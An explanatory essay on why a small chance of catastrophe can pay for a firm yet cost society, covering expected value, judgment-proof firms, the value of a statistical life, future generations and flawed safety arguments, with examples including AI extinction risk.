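# Why a Small Chance of Catastrophe Can Be a Good Bet for a Firm and a Bad One for Society

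## Expected value, external costs and the value of a life

Some business projects, such as nuclear plants and deepwater oil wells, offer a large, likely profit together with a very small chance of disaster. In a disaster, most of the damage falls on people outside the firm, and the firm cannot lose more than it owns. The same project can therefore be a good bet for the firm and a bad one for society as a whole. Economists and legal scholars have studied this gap for decades, mostly in work on accident law and on the costs and benefits of regulation. Measuring it requires some arithmetic with probabilities and a way to put deaths and money on the same scale, which is harder.

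### Expected value

The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Zeckhauser (1996), in *The Economics of Catastrophes*, gives the example of a coming flood that has two chances in three of staying less than 12 feet above normal and one chance in three of going higher. An unprotected town loses 20 in the lower flood and 100 in the higher one, in arbitrary units, so its expected loss is 2/3 × 20 + 1/3 × 100, or about 47. (Zeckhauser's text gives the loss in the lower flood as 30, but his table gives 20, which fits his totals.) A levee stops the lower flood completely, but higher water breaks through and causes a loss of 150, more than if there were no levee. The expected loss with the levee is 50, slightly worse than doing nothing. Wetlands that soak up some of the water reduce the two losses to 15 and 80, for an expected loss of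 about 37, the lowest of the three. He thinks people might well choose the levee anyway, because it makes one of the two floods harmless.

The same arithmetic works for a firm with a dangerous project. Let p be the probability that the project causes the catastrophe. G is the firm's gain if no catastrophe happens, and W is the most the firm can lose, which is roughly its net worth plus its insurance. Insurance belongs in W because an insurer who prices a policy fairly charges the firm p times the cover in advance. For society, B is the total gain if no catastrophe happens, including G and the benefit to customers and others, and L is the loss if the catastrophe does happen. Then:

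Private expected value = (1 − p)G − pW

Social expected value = (1 − p)B − pL

The social figure equals the private one plus (1 − p)(B − G) − p(L − W). The first term, (1 − p)(B − G), is the expected benefit to people other than the firm, and p(L − W) is the expected harm that the firm does not bear. If L is greater than W, the firm does not bear all the harm from its project, but society loses on balance only if pL is greater than (1 − p)B.

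A sum like this gives 130 deaths in one plane crash the same weight as 130 deaths scattered over the roads, but most people give the crash more. Zeckhauser recalls that a 1994 crash near Pittsburgh, which killed about 130 people, was considered a catastrophe, while the thousand or so deaths in car accidents that week were not. He regards the extra weight given to the crash as overcounting. One could reply that losing a whole town at once destroys things that scattered deaths do not, in which case that additional loss should be included in L.

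### External cost

An external cost is one that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Air pollution is the standard example. A power company pays for its fuel and staff, but not for the harm its smoke does to the health of people downwind. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its limit on fine particles in the air. It estimated that in 2032 the change would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and bring up to $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent (quoted in Hubbell and Krupnick 2026, *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*). Those are upper-end figures, but even a tenth of that return would mean that polluters had passed up many measures whose benefits to other people were several times their cost.

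The polluters acted as firms ordinarily do, expanding an activity as long as each additional unit brings in more than it costs them. When part of the cost falls on others, a firm expands past the point where an additional unit does more harm than good overall. Disaster risk works the same way, except that the external cost is a probability times a harm, p(L − W), and in most years no loss appears in anyone's accounts.

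The traditional remedy is to let the victims sue. If the firm must pay for all the harm it causes, and has the money to do so, then W is as large as L and the firm faces the full expected loss when it decides. (It may then be too cautious. A firm that pays all of L but collects only G, when the project is worth B to everyone, will turn down some projects that society would want.)

### Limited liability and the judgment-proof firm

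Lawsuits can make a firm pay for the harm it causes only up to what it can afford. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they put into a company and, with rare exceptions, nothing more, so accident victims can take the company's assets but not its owners' houses. A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court would award, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it.

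Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings liability of $100,000 exactly like one that brings liability of $30,000. He notes that large enterprises can have the same problem, because harmful drugs, oil spills or a release of radioactive material could exhaust even a large enterprise's assets.

An uninsured firm worth $100 million might run a plant that could do $1 billion of harm. The first $100 million of damages would bankrupt the firm, and its owners would lose nothing more from the other $900 million, or from another $9 billion. If the chance of the accident is 1 in 100, the firm counts an expected loss of $1 million, while society should count $10 million.

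That affects whether the firm builds the plant. If G is $5 million, the private expected value is 0.99 × $5 million − $1 million, or $3.95 million, and the firm goes ahead. If nobody else benefits, B is also $5 million and the social expected value is about minus $5 million. If customers and others gain enough to raise B to $20 million, the social expected value is plus $9.8 million. The firm's expected value is $3.95 million in both cases. In Shavell's model, the whole benefit goes to the party that takes the risk, so B equals G. The model therefore doesn't cover a plant whose owner could never pay for the damage but which still benefits society because customers gain so much.

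A firm's limited assets also affect how much it spends on safety. In Shavell's model, a firm spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but by less with each further dollar. If an accident does harm L, society does best when x + p(x)L is as small as possible, which means adding precautions until the last dollar of care saves just one dollar of expected harm. A firm that cares only about its own expected losses, and can lose only its assets W, minimises x + p(x)W instead. If W is a tenth of L, a dollar of care has to cut the probability ten times as much to be worth spending for the firm as it does for society. Shavell shows that care falls as assets fall, and that a firm with little enough to lose takes no care.

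Suppose a piece of equipment costs $1.5 million and would cut the accident risk from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100. It would save society $10 million in expected harm but save the firm only $1 million, so the firm doesn't buy it.

That result assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays for any harm it causes. Shavell finds the problem less severe under a negligence rule, where the firm pays only if it failed to take proper care. In the example, a firm without the equipment expects to lose 2 percent of $100 million, or $2 million, while a firm with the equipment owes nothing whatever happens. The firm therefore buys the equipment for $1.5 million. But the victims then bear all of the remaining expected harm, still $10 million, and the firm has even less reason to consider whether it should be running the plant.

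Insurance could in principle close the gap, but a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. At a fair price, full cover for the $1 billion accident, which has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, costs $10 million. Nine-tenths of that premium covers damages the firm would never have paid. In Shavell's model, a firm that cares only about expected value buys no cover, and one that dislikes risk buys none until its assets pass a certain level. Governments can require cover or a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005) warned in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules may also keep out some firms that ought to be in business. Governments can also widen the gap with a liability cap, a legal limit on the damages a firm must pay, as the United States does for nuclear accidents.

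The model optimistically assumes that, under strict liability, every injurer pays up to the limit of its assets. If victims cannot prove who harmed them, W is even smaller. However, managers can lose their careers and reputations whatever the company is worth, and Shavell himself points out that the threat of prison can deter people whom the threat of losing their assets would not.

### The value of a statistical life

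Most catastrophes kill people, and L has to include those deaths. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,410 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $14.1 million and could expect one fewer death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $14.1 million.

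The name "value of a statistical life" misleads people. The number is a rate of exchange between money and small risks. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, stress that it is not what a person or a government would pay to prevent a death with certainty. Researchers estimate it in two main ways. Some compare wages in jobs with different risks of fatal injury, which uses real behaviour, but dangerous jobs also differ from safe ones in other ways. Others survey people about what they would pay to reduce a risk. Surveys can describe exactly the right risk, but they depend on people understanding a question about 1 in 10,000.

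US agencies use figures well above $10 million. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the Department of Health and Human Services' figure for 2026 as $14.1 million, with a low value of $6.6 million and a high value of $21.5 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with an update effective from March 2026, gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The EPA recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts then update. The close agreement is slightly less impressive than it looks because all three agencies rely mainly on wage studies. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, relied on surveys from around the world. Robinson and colleagues put its figure for 2015 at about $4 million, compared with $9 million to $10 million for the US agencies.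 Income explains only part of the difference.

An agency can also decline to use such a figure. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, saying it lacked confidence in the estimates. Hubbell (who used to lead the EPA group that did this work) and Krupnick object that the agency had published ranges alongside its central estimates for decades, and that the new analysis covered the uncertainty in industry's costs in six lines. Their objection seems right on the arithmetic, because leaving a benefit out of a sum counts it as zero, and nobody in the dispute has offered evidence that zero is the best guess.

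Figures differ far more between countries. In *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) estimate an average of 10.29 million international dollars in high-income countries and 0.36 million in low-income ones. (An international dollar buys about as much in any country as a US dollar buys in the United States.) What people can pay is limited by the money they have. Robinson and colleagues note that Americans will pay close to $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, which would take most or all of a year's income in poorer countries. Few studies come from those countries, so Pega and colleagues take the American value, about 156 times annual income per head, and apply that multiple everywhere. If they assume instead that the value falls faster than income, the figure for low-income countries drops to 0.06 million.

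By these averages, L for a disaster that kills 1,000 people is about $10 billion in rich countries and $360 million in poor ones. The second figure is smaller because it reflects what poor people can afford. Pega and colleagues tell analysts to report separately who gains and who loses.

Economists also disagree about applying the value of a life to a disaster that could kill everyone. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, call it a local measure, which applies only to trading small amounts of money for small changes in risk. They expect that a person or a society would pay much more to avoid certain death. They also write that adding up the value across a whole population can easily give a total greater than the value of everything the country will produce in the next 40 years.

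In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) deliberately applies the value of a life to the risk of human extinction. If a life is worth $10 million and advanced AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year of US output per head. He argues that the money buys the rest of a life, perhaps 40 years or more, so spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year for a decade or two could be reasonable. He also cites a model he built with two colleagues, in which society would have given up 28 percent of a year's output to avoid the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans actually lost about 4 percent by cutting back economic activity. This comparison is only a rough check, because Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount and the cutbacks did not prevent all the deaths.

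The strength of Martin and Pindyck's objection depends on p. If a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone, each person faces a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is smaller than the risks in the usual examples. At $14.1 million a life, each person would pay $141 to eliminate that risk, so nobody would need to pay millions, and the payments across the population would add up to exactly pL. At Jones's 1 percent, the risk is a thousand times larger and the extrapolation is much less reliable. At either level of risk, the total counts only people now alive. Jones gives later generations no weight in his main calculation and says that counting them would raise the answer, though by how much depends more on philosophy than on wage data.

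## A firm with a one-in-a-million risk

Suppose a firm has a new product that will almost certainly earn it $10 billion but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth. These numbers are illustrative, and only some of them could change a great deal without altering the conclusion.

The probability p is 1 in 1,000,000, and G is $10 billion. W is $100 billion, so the firm is very large. The catastrophe kills 8 billion people. Valuing each life at $10 million makes L $80 quadrillion, several hundred times what the world produces in a year. For now, only the firm gains from the product, so B is also $10 billion.

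| | Firm | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if no catastrophe | G = $10 billion | B = $10 billion |
| Loss in a catastrophe | W = $100 billion | L = $80 quadrillion |
| Expected gain | $9,999,990,000 | $9,999,990,000 |
| Expected loss | $100,000 | $80,000,000,000 |
| Expected value | $9,999,890,000 | −$70,000,010,000 |

The firm expects to gain about $10 billion, and society expects to lose about $70 billion. The firm bears one part in 800,000 of the expected loss from a catastrophe, so it would go ahead even if the product earned only $1 million. If its engineers found a way to remove the risk, society would be willing to pay $80 billion for it, but the firm would pay at most $110,000, which is p times everything it stands to lose, including the $10 billion gain.

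The $80 billion is only $10 from each of 8 billion people to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. The expected number of deaths is 8,000. *How large should an extinction bounty be?*, a page on Extinction Bounties, a site that proposes fines for dangerous AI development, makes a nearly identical calculation with a population of 8.2 billion and gets $82 billion.

The expected toll is 8,000 deaths whether or not anyone notices their own share of the risk, so people's indifference to a risk this small would be a poor reason for setting L to zero. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner conjectured that the amount people will pay to avoid a risk falls faster than the risk itself, until they might ask for nothing to bear a truly minuscule one. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about asking a court to prevent the end of the world, rejects this on the ground that a life is worth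 the same however likely it is to be lost, but Posner may well be right about how people behave.

### How large the disaster has to be

Society loses on balance when the expected loss, pL, is greater than the expected gain, (1 − p)B. When p is one in a million, L must be more than about a million times B. For a $10 billion gain, L would have to exceed about $10 quadrillion, or a billion deaths at $10 million a life, and very few disasters are that large.

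| Deaths | L | Expected loss to society | Social expected value if B is $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 billion | $10,000 | +$10 billion |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | $10 million | +$9.99 billion |
| 100 million | $1 quadrillion | $1 billion | +$9 billion |
| 1 billion | $10 quadrillion | $10 billion | about zero |
| 8 billion | $80 quadrillion | $80 billion | −$70 billion |

A disaster that killed a million people would be among the worst in history, and the firm could pay for only 1 percent of the damage. But because the chance of the disaster is one in a million, the expected loss would be just $10 million. Society would come out almost $10 billion ahead in expectation, even though the firm wouldn't bear the full cost of the risk.

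The firm still has too little reason to take care, as in Shavell's model, because it would not pay for 99 percent of the harm. It would pay at most $110,000 to remove a risk that costs society $10 million.

Making the firm richer does little to fix this. If W were $1 trillion, the firm's expected loss would be $1 million, and it would still go ahead. The firm would refuse a $10 billion gain at these odds only if W were about $10 quadrillion or more, and no firm or insurer has anything close to that.

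### What customers gain

The calculation so far leaves out any gain to customers, which is unrealistic for most products. People usually buy a product because it is worth more to them than its price, and that difference belongs in B. It can be very large for new products. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2 percent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, mostly through lower prices.

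If the firm's $10 billion is 2.2 percent of the total, B is about $455 billion. The expected loss is still $80 billion, so society now gains about $375 billion, while the firm's own calculation stays the same.

This reversal would hold even if the firm kept somewhat more than 2.2 percent of the value it creates. B has to be above $80 billion, so society gains as long as the firm keeps less than one-eighth. But Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century and most of the American economy, so it is a poor guide to any one product. A firm with a strong patent and no close competitors might keep far more than an eighth. The gains and the risk also fall on different people, because everyone bears the $10 risk, including the many who could never afford the product.

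In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh gives a common description of the problem, in which firms and states capture much of the benefit of a dangerous new technology but bear only a fraction of the harm. The firm in the example does bear only a fraction of the harm, but if Nordhaus's estimate is right, firms usually keep only a small share of the benefit too. Their share of the harm is even smaller, so a firm's profits are a poor guide to whether its project is good or bad for society.

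B can be small even when customers love the product, because B is the gain compared with what would have happened otherwise, and a rival may have been about to supply the same thing. Suppose customers would get the $455 billion of value evenly over 20 years, or about $23 billion a year, and a rival could offer a harmless version one year later. Launching now gives the world one extra year of the product, so B is about $23 billion and society loses $57 billion on balance. Ignoring interest, the rival would have to be more than three and a half years behind for the risk to be worth taking.

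B can even be smaller than G. If the firm makes its $10 billion by being first, and the rival would otherwise have earned that profit, the firm's owners gain what the rival's owners lose, and the world is no richer.

All of this assumes that the rival's version is safe. If it carries the same one-in-a-million risk and the rival will launch it regardless, the first firm cannot remove that risk by holding back. It can only avoid adding a second one, if the two products could each cause a catastrophe independently.

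### Lives in poorer countries

Ten million dollars per statistical life is below the official US figures, but most people live in countries where incomes are much lower, which makes that value much lower too.

Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, estimate values for the rest of the world by scaling a US value of $9.6 million in proportion to income. They get $6.4 million for high-income countries, $1.2 million for upper-middle-income ones, $420,000 for lower-middle-income ones and $107,000 for low-income ones. According to World Bank slides by Gill (2025), these groups had 15.7, 35.1, 40.3 and 8.9 percent of the world's population in 2022, respectively. Weighted by those shares, the average value is about $1.6 million per life.

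Other averages are higher. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives a global figure of $2.7 million, and Pega and colleagues give 3.76 million international dollars. Some of the difference comes from the use of international dollars. Viscusi and Masterman's figures are also in 2015 dollars and would be larger today.

| Average value of a life | Expected loss to society | Social expected value if B is $10 billion |
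|---|---|---|
| $10 million (the base example) | $80 billion | −$70 billion |
| 3.76 million international dollars (Pega and colleagues) | $30 billion | −$20 billion |
| $2.7 million (OECD) | $22 billion | −$12 billion |
| $1.6 million (Viscusi and Masterman, weighted by population) | $13 billion | −$3 billion |

Society still loses in every row, though only narrowly in the last, because the break-even value is $1.25 million a life. The lower values of a life matter more once customers benefit. At the OECD's average, B only has to exceed $22 billion to outweigh the risk, so society gains whenever the firm keeps less than about 46 percent of the value it creates.

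It is questionable whether values that vary with income belong in this sum. On Viscusi and Masterman's figures, high-income countries have 15.7 percent of the people but account for about 63 percent of L. One way to make sense of this is to imagine that the firm has to buy everyone's consent. Someone in a rich country would want $6.40 to accept the risk, while someone in one of the poorest would accept 11 cents, because 11 cents buys things they need more urgently. The total bill would be about $13 billion, more than the product earns.

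Economists have a good reason to use low values when a poor country's government is spending its own people's money, since the people might prefer food or schools to a slightly lower risk of death. But in the example nobody pays the 11 cents to get people's consent, and the firm's owners keep the money. The OECD recommends values that vary by country by default, but it accepts that analysts might use a single value when one policy affects mortality in many countries, as with air pollution or climate change. The case for a single value seems at least as strong when one firm imposes a risk on the whole world.

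A government could also leave foreigners out of its calculation. If it counts only the 330 million people in the United States, at $10 million each, a one-in-a-million risk of killing them all has an expected cost of $3.3 billion. An American regulator who counted this way would approve the project, provided that the firm's $10 billion gain went to Americans, because the net benefit would be $6.7 billion. At the US Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million a life, the expected cost would still be only $4.7 billion. The regulator and the rest of the world could agree about p and the value of a life and still disagree about the project, because they count different people.

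Chevalier (2025) objects to adding up individual lives. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones, who applied the value of a life to the risk of extinction from AI, she looks instead at what the United States spends on protection from asteroids. She estimates that a decade of work on deflecting them cost up to $3 billion and lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 12 in a million over the following ten years. With 340 million Americans, that is about $0.75 million per expected life saved. If the same figure applied to all 8 billion people in the example, the expected loss would be $6 billion and society would gain $4 billion.

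Her calculation assumes that another dollar of asteroid defence would have bought as much safety as the last one. Without that assumption, the $0.75 million mostly measures what the protection cost, and people often pay less for a thing than it is worth to them. She allows that the public may really regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. But she also suggests that people may misjudge very small risks, and that countries may be leaving each other to pay. Inadequate government spending is therefore weak evidence that people place a low value on lives. A 2023 Pew survey she cites found that only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

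### People not yet born

L has so far included only people who are now alive. If everyone dies, nobody is born afterwards, and some people would count that as most of the loss. Leigh's lecture expresses the difference with a formula for society's welfare. The formula multiplies the value of each year's consumption by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards, and adds up the results. Consumption falls after a war or a pandemic and later recovers, but extinction makes the survival term zero permanently, so every later year adds nothing to the total.

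Philosophers disagree about whether those missing years are a loss. Under what Derek Parfit called the total view, more wellbeing makes an outcome better, so preventing a trillion happy lives is a very great loss. Under a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist are not worse off. Someone who holds this second view would leave L at $80 quadrillion. Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional good lives have no value at all, though he grants that the total view also has difficulties.

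Estimates for the total view are easy to calculate but hard to defend. *The Black Hole Case* values one year of life at $129,000, a figure from a study of the cost-effectiveness of kidney dialysis, and multiplies it by the world's population and by the number of years the Earth has left. With 8 billion people, each year of human survival is worth about $1 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing it is an expected loss of about $1 billion. If humanity would otherwise last another 1,000 years, the expected loss is roughly $1 trillion, more than twice the $455 billion that customers and the firm together gain in the generous version of the example. Society would lose on balance if humanity had more than about 440 years left.

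Discounting can undo this. Economists usually give a benefit less weight the later it comes, often 3 to 5 percent less for each year of delay. At 5 percent, an endless future counts as much as 20 undiscounted years, and the expected loss is only about $21 billion. (This is below the original $80 billion partly because $129,000 a year is a lower valuation than $10 million a life, and partly because discounting also reduces the value of the remaining years of people now alive.) At 1 percent, the expected loss is $103 billion. It exceeds a benefit of $455 billion only if the rate is below about a quarter of 1 percent.

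Leigh argues that discount rates meant for income make little sense for lives. At 5 percent, one person alive today counts for more than 8 billion people living 500 years from now. This is a strong objection to using 5 percent, but we would still need to know which rate to use instead, how many future people there would be, and whether they would have good lives.

Counting future people can also raise B, since a useful invention may benefit them for centuries. This correction is usually much smaller than the one to L, because someone else would probably have invented the thing eventually, whereas extinction is permanent.

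### The managers' own lives

The catastrophe would kill the firm's managers too, but at these odds that does almost nothing to bring their interests into line with everyone else's. A one-in-a-million risk of death costs each manager $10, so a hundred managers add $1,000 to the firm's expected loss of $100,000. If the firm also counts 10,000 employees and four relatives for each of them, that adds another $500,000, which is one part in 20,000 of the expected gain.

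A manager who expects a $10 million bonus from the project would have to value her own life at $10 trillion before the danger to herself outweighed the bonus.

Most people also care whether humanity survives, apart from their own safety. In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace argues that someone can strongly want humanity to survive and still take a small chance with it, as long as they don't value its survival enormously more than everything else they want. In one of her examples, a person must decide whether to deploy the largest AI model yet built or try to call the project off. They think there is a 1 percent chance that this model is the dangerous one. They care a great deal about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as they care about their career. To them, a 1 percent risk to humanity's future is therefore less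 bad than losing a tenth of their career, so they deploy the model if calling off the project would do them more harm than that.

If a person values humanity's future as much as 100,000 of their own careers, a one-in-a-million risk of destroying it is still an expected loss of only a tenth of a career. Or suppose a manager would give up everything she owns, say $50 million, to save humanity from certain destruction. By the same reasoning, she would give up $50 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of it, but her $10 million bonus is worth 200,000 times that.

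Grace's other example is about minor decisions. Someone who believes that giving work to AI systems is gradually taking control away from humanity can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. Hiring the AI once adds so little to the problem that they do it, and millions of others with the same worry may do the same.

The incentive to launch is even stronger if other firms are likely to launch too. If a manager thinks another firm is 90 percent likely to launch an equally dangerous product whatever she decides, holding back removes only a tenth of the risk, or one chance in ten million. Grace points out that if everybody reasons this way, they may all deploy systems that none of them would have deployed if the decision had been theirs alone.

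She reasons from incentives and gives no evidence of how people in that position behave. Her best support is a comparison with charity, where people rarely give large parts of their wealth to poorer strangers who would benefit more from the money. Still, she treats concern for humanity as something people trade against their salaries at a fixed rate. Many people instead follow rules about what they may do to others, and some would refuse to gamble with everyone's life at any odds. But a firm that needs only a few willing managers can probably find them, because it can replace those who refuse.

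## How the answer changes with the assumed probability

The one-in-a-million risk in the example was an assumption. A firm would make the same decision at almost any small value of p, but society's answer depends heavily on it. Collecting the terms in p shows why:

Private expected value = G − p(G + W)

Social expected value = B − p(B + L)

Both expected values fall in a straight line as p rises, but society's falls much faster because L is so much larger than W. The break-even probability is the value of p at which an expected value is zero. For the firm it is G/(G + W), which is 10/110, or 1 in 11. For society it is B/(B + L), or about 1 in 8 million. These probabilities are almost six powers of ten apart, and anywhere between them the expected value is positive for the firm and negative for society.

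| Probability of catastrophe | Firm's expected value | Society's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | +$10 billion | +$9.2 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | +$10 billion | +$2 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | +$10 billion | −$70 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | +$10 billion | −$790 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | +$9.99 billion | −$8 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | +$9.89 billion | −$80 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | +$8.9 billion | −$800 trillion |
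| 1 in 10 | −$1 billion | −$8 quadrillion |

At 1 in 100, the expected number of deaths is 80 million, and the firm still expects to make almost $9 billion.

The firm's break-even probability depends only on the ratio of W to G. A firm with $1 billion to lose and the same $10 billion to gain would go ahead at any probability of catastrophe up to 10 in 11. For a firm with $1 trillion to lose, the break-even is just under 1 percent, which is still tens of thousands of times society's.

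Few real managers would accept a 9 percent chance of killing everyone, if only because they would die too. When the chance of catastrophe was 1 in a million, the lives of the firm's employees and their relatives added almost nothing to its expected loss, but at 1 in 100 they add $5 billion. If the firm counts those lives as a possible loss, its break-even probability falls from 1 in 11 to 1 in 61.

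Society's break-even depends on the values of B and L, which are themselves open to argument.

| Assumptions | Society's break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Base example | 1 in 8 million |
| Gains to customers raise B to $455 billion | 1 in 176,000 |
| An average life is worth $1.6 million | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Both of these changes | 1 in 28,000 |
| Base example, but L is 1,000 years of human life at $129,000 a year each | 1 in 100 million |

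If B is $455 billion, society gains when p is 1 in a million but loses $345 billion when p is 1 in 100,000. So even a very valuable product benefits society only if p is low, and someone has to know that p is low.

### When nobody knows the probability

Suppose p is equally likely to be 1 in 100 million or 1 in a million. Society would gain $9.2 billion from the project in the first case and lose $70 billion in the second. That is an average loss of about $30 billion, so without more information society does best to abandon the project. A study that settled which figure was right would let society keep the project if p were 1 in 100 million. Since there is a 50% chance of that, the study is worth half of $9.2 billion, or $4.6 billion, to society. The firm would launch whatever the study found, so it has no financial reason to find out how dangerous its product is unless a regulator or a customer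 insists.

Expected value is linear in p, so we can replace an uncertain p with its mean and get the same answer. The mean can be much higher than a typical estimate. If three equally credible experts put p at 1 in a billion, 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000, society gains in expectation at the middle estimate. But the mean is about 1 in 300,000, almost entirely because of the highest estimate, and at that probability society's expected loss is $259 billion.

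A lognormal distribution, which looks like a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, is a common way to describe this kind of uncertainty. If its median is 1 in 10 million and its standard deviation is a factor of ten, there is about a two-thirds chance that p lies between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a million. The mean of a lognormal is its median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. Here σ is ln 10, or about 2.3, so the mean is about 14 times the median, or 1.4 in a million. Society gains $2 billion if p is set to the median but loses $103 billion if p is set to the mean.

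Someone with these beliefs should reject the project, even though they would think there was a 54 percent chance that p was below society's break-even point. More than 60 percent of the mean of p comes from the 2.3 percent chance that p is above 1 in 100,000.

The median is so close to the break-even probability that even a standard deviation of a factor of two would turn society's expected gain into a loss. With B at $455 billion, the standard deviation would have to be a factor of about 17 to do that, and a factor of ten would still leave society with an expected gain of $341 billion.

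Because the decision depends on the mean of p, anyone who thinks there is even a 1 in 8,000 chance that p is 1 in 1,000 has reached society's break-even from that possibility alone. This is a problem because it's easy to assign such a chance to almost any frightening story, and very hard to show that it's too high. But Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that estimates of catastrophic risk don't need to be perfectly accurate, since it is often enough to know that the risk exceeds some low value. In the base example, if every credible estimate is above 1 in 8 million, the differences among them don't affect the decision.

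### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Nobody can observe a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world. Scientists have to calculate it, and their calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is really the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. The probability that matters for a decision also includes the other case:

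P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, a scientific argument implies a risk of one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so they give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, they think catastrophe is highly unlikely, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million, for a total of just over one in a million. For the firm's product, this correction would turn a social gain of $9.9 billion into a loss of $70 billion.

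When an argument puts the probability of catastrophe very low, almost all of the risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed, so an even lower estimate barely reduces the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk at Oxford in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. If the argument for such a figure had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument meant a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, the total risk would still be about one in a million.

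Ord and colleagues base the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw partly on retractions. Journals had withdrawn about 6 in 100,000 of the papers in a large database of biomedical research. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flawed papers could be higher. But over a third of retractions involve misconduct rather than honest error, and biomedical papers may be a poor guide to physics or engineering.

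Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into mistakes of theory, model and calculation. A flaw in theory led Lord Kelvin to underestimate the age of the Earth. He calculated from the flow of heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, which was far too young, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Calculation errors are more ordinary, and studies suggest that hospital staff get 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues think risk analysts are probably more careful than that, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest an error rate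 of about 1 in 1,000 for each simple calculation. If the theory, the model and the calculations each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the argument would have about a 3 in 1,000 chance of being flawed.

The probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. In the base example, where the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, society loses only if this probability is above about 1 in 8,000. A reasonable starting point is the probability we would have given if nobody had made the argument. For a new toothpaste, that is surely far below 1 in 8,000. For an engineered virus that spreads through the air, it might not be. The estimate also depends on which mistakes count as flaws. A slip that changes the estimated risk from one in a billion to two in a billion is harmless, and counting such slips as flaws lowers the average risk across all flawed arguments.

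Ord and colleagues argue that when the stated probability is almost zero, the true figure could be much higher but only slightly lower, even though an error could have gone in either direction. They also argue that their reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Nobody knows of a way it could, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two risks cancel out. It is less clear what to do about a new technology when someone has described how it could cause a catastrophe but most experts think that mechanism is impossible.

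They admit that their own argument could be flawed. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that we should accept the original estimate of one in a billion. The remaining 10 percent chance that one in a million is right still raises the total probability to about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the original figure. They take this as evidence that their conclusion holds even if there is a lot of doubt about their argument. But in the base example society comes out $2 billion ahead at 1 in 10 million, so that much doubt would be enough to restore the original decision.

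A better remedy is a second argument that doesn't rely on the first. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. The total risk falls to about 2 in a billion. But real arguments often share assumptions. If a tenth of the flaws in the first argument would also ruin the second, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 10,000, and the total risk is about 1 in 10 million. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently. They also suggest that a second team try to show there is a danger, and that the two teams criticise each other's work in turn.

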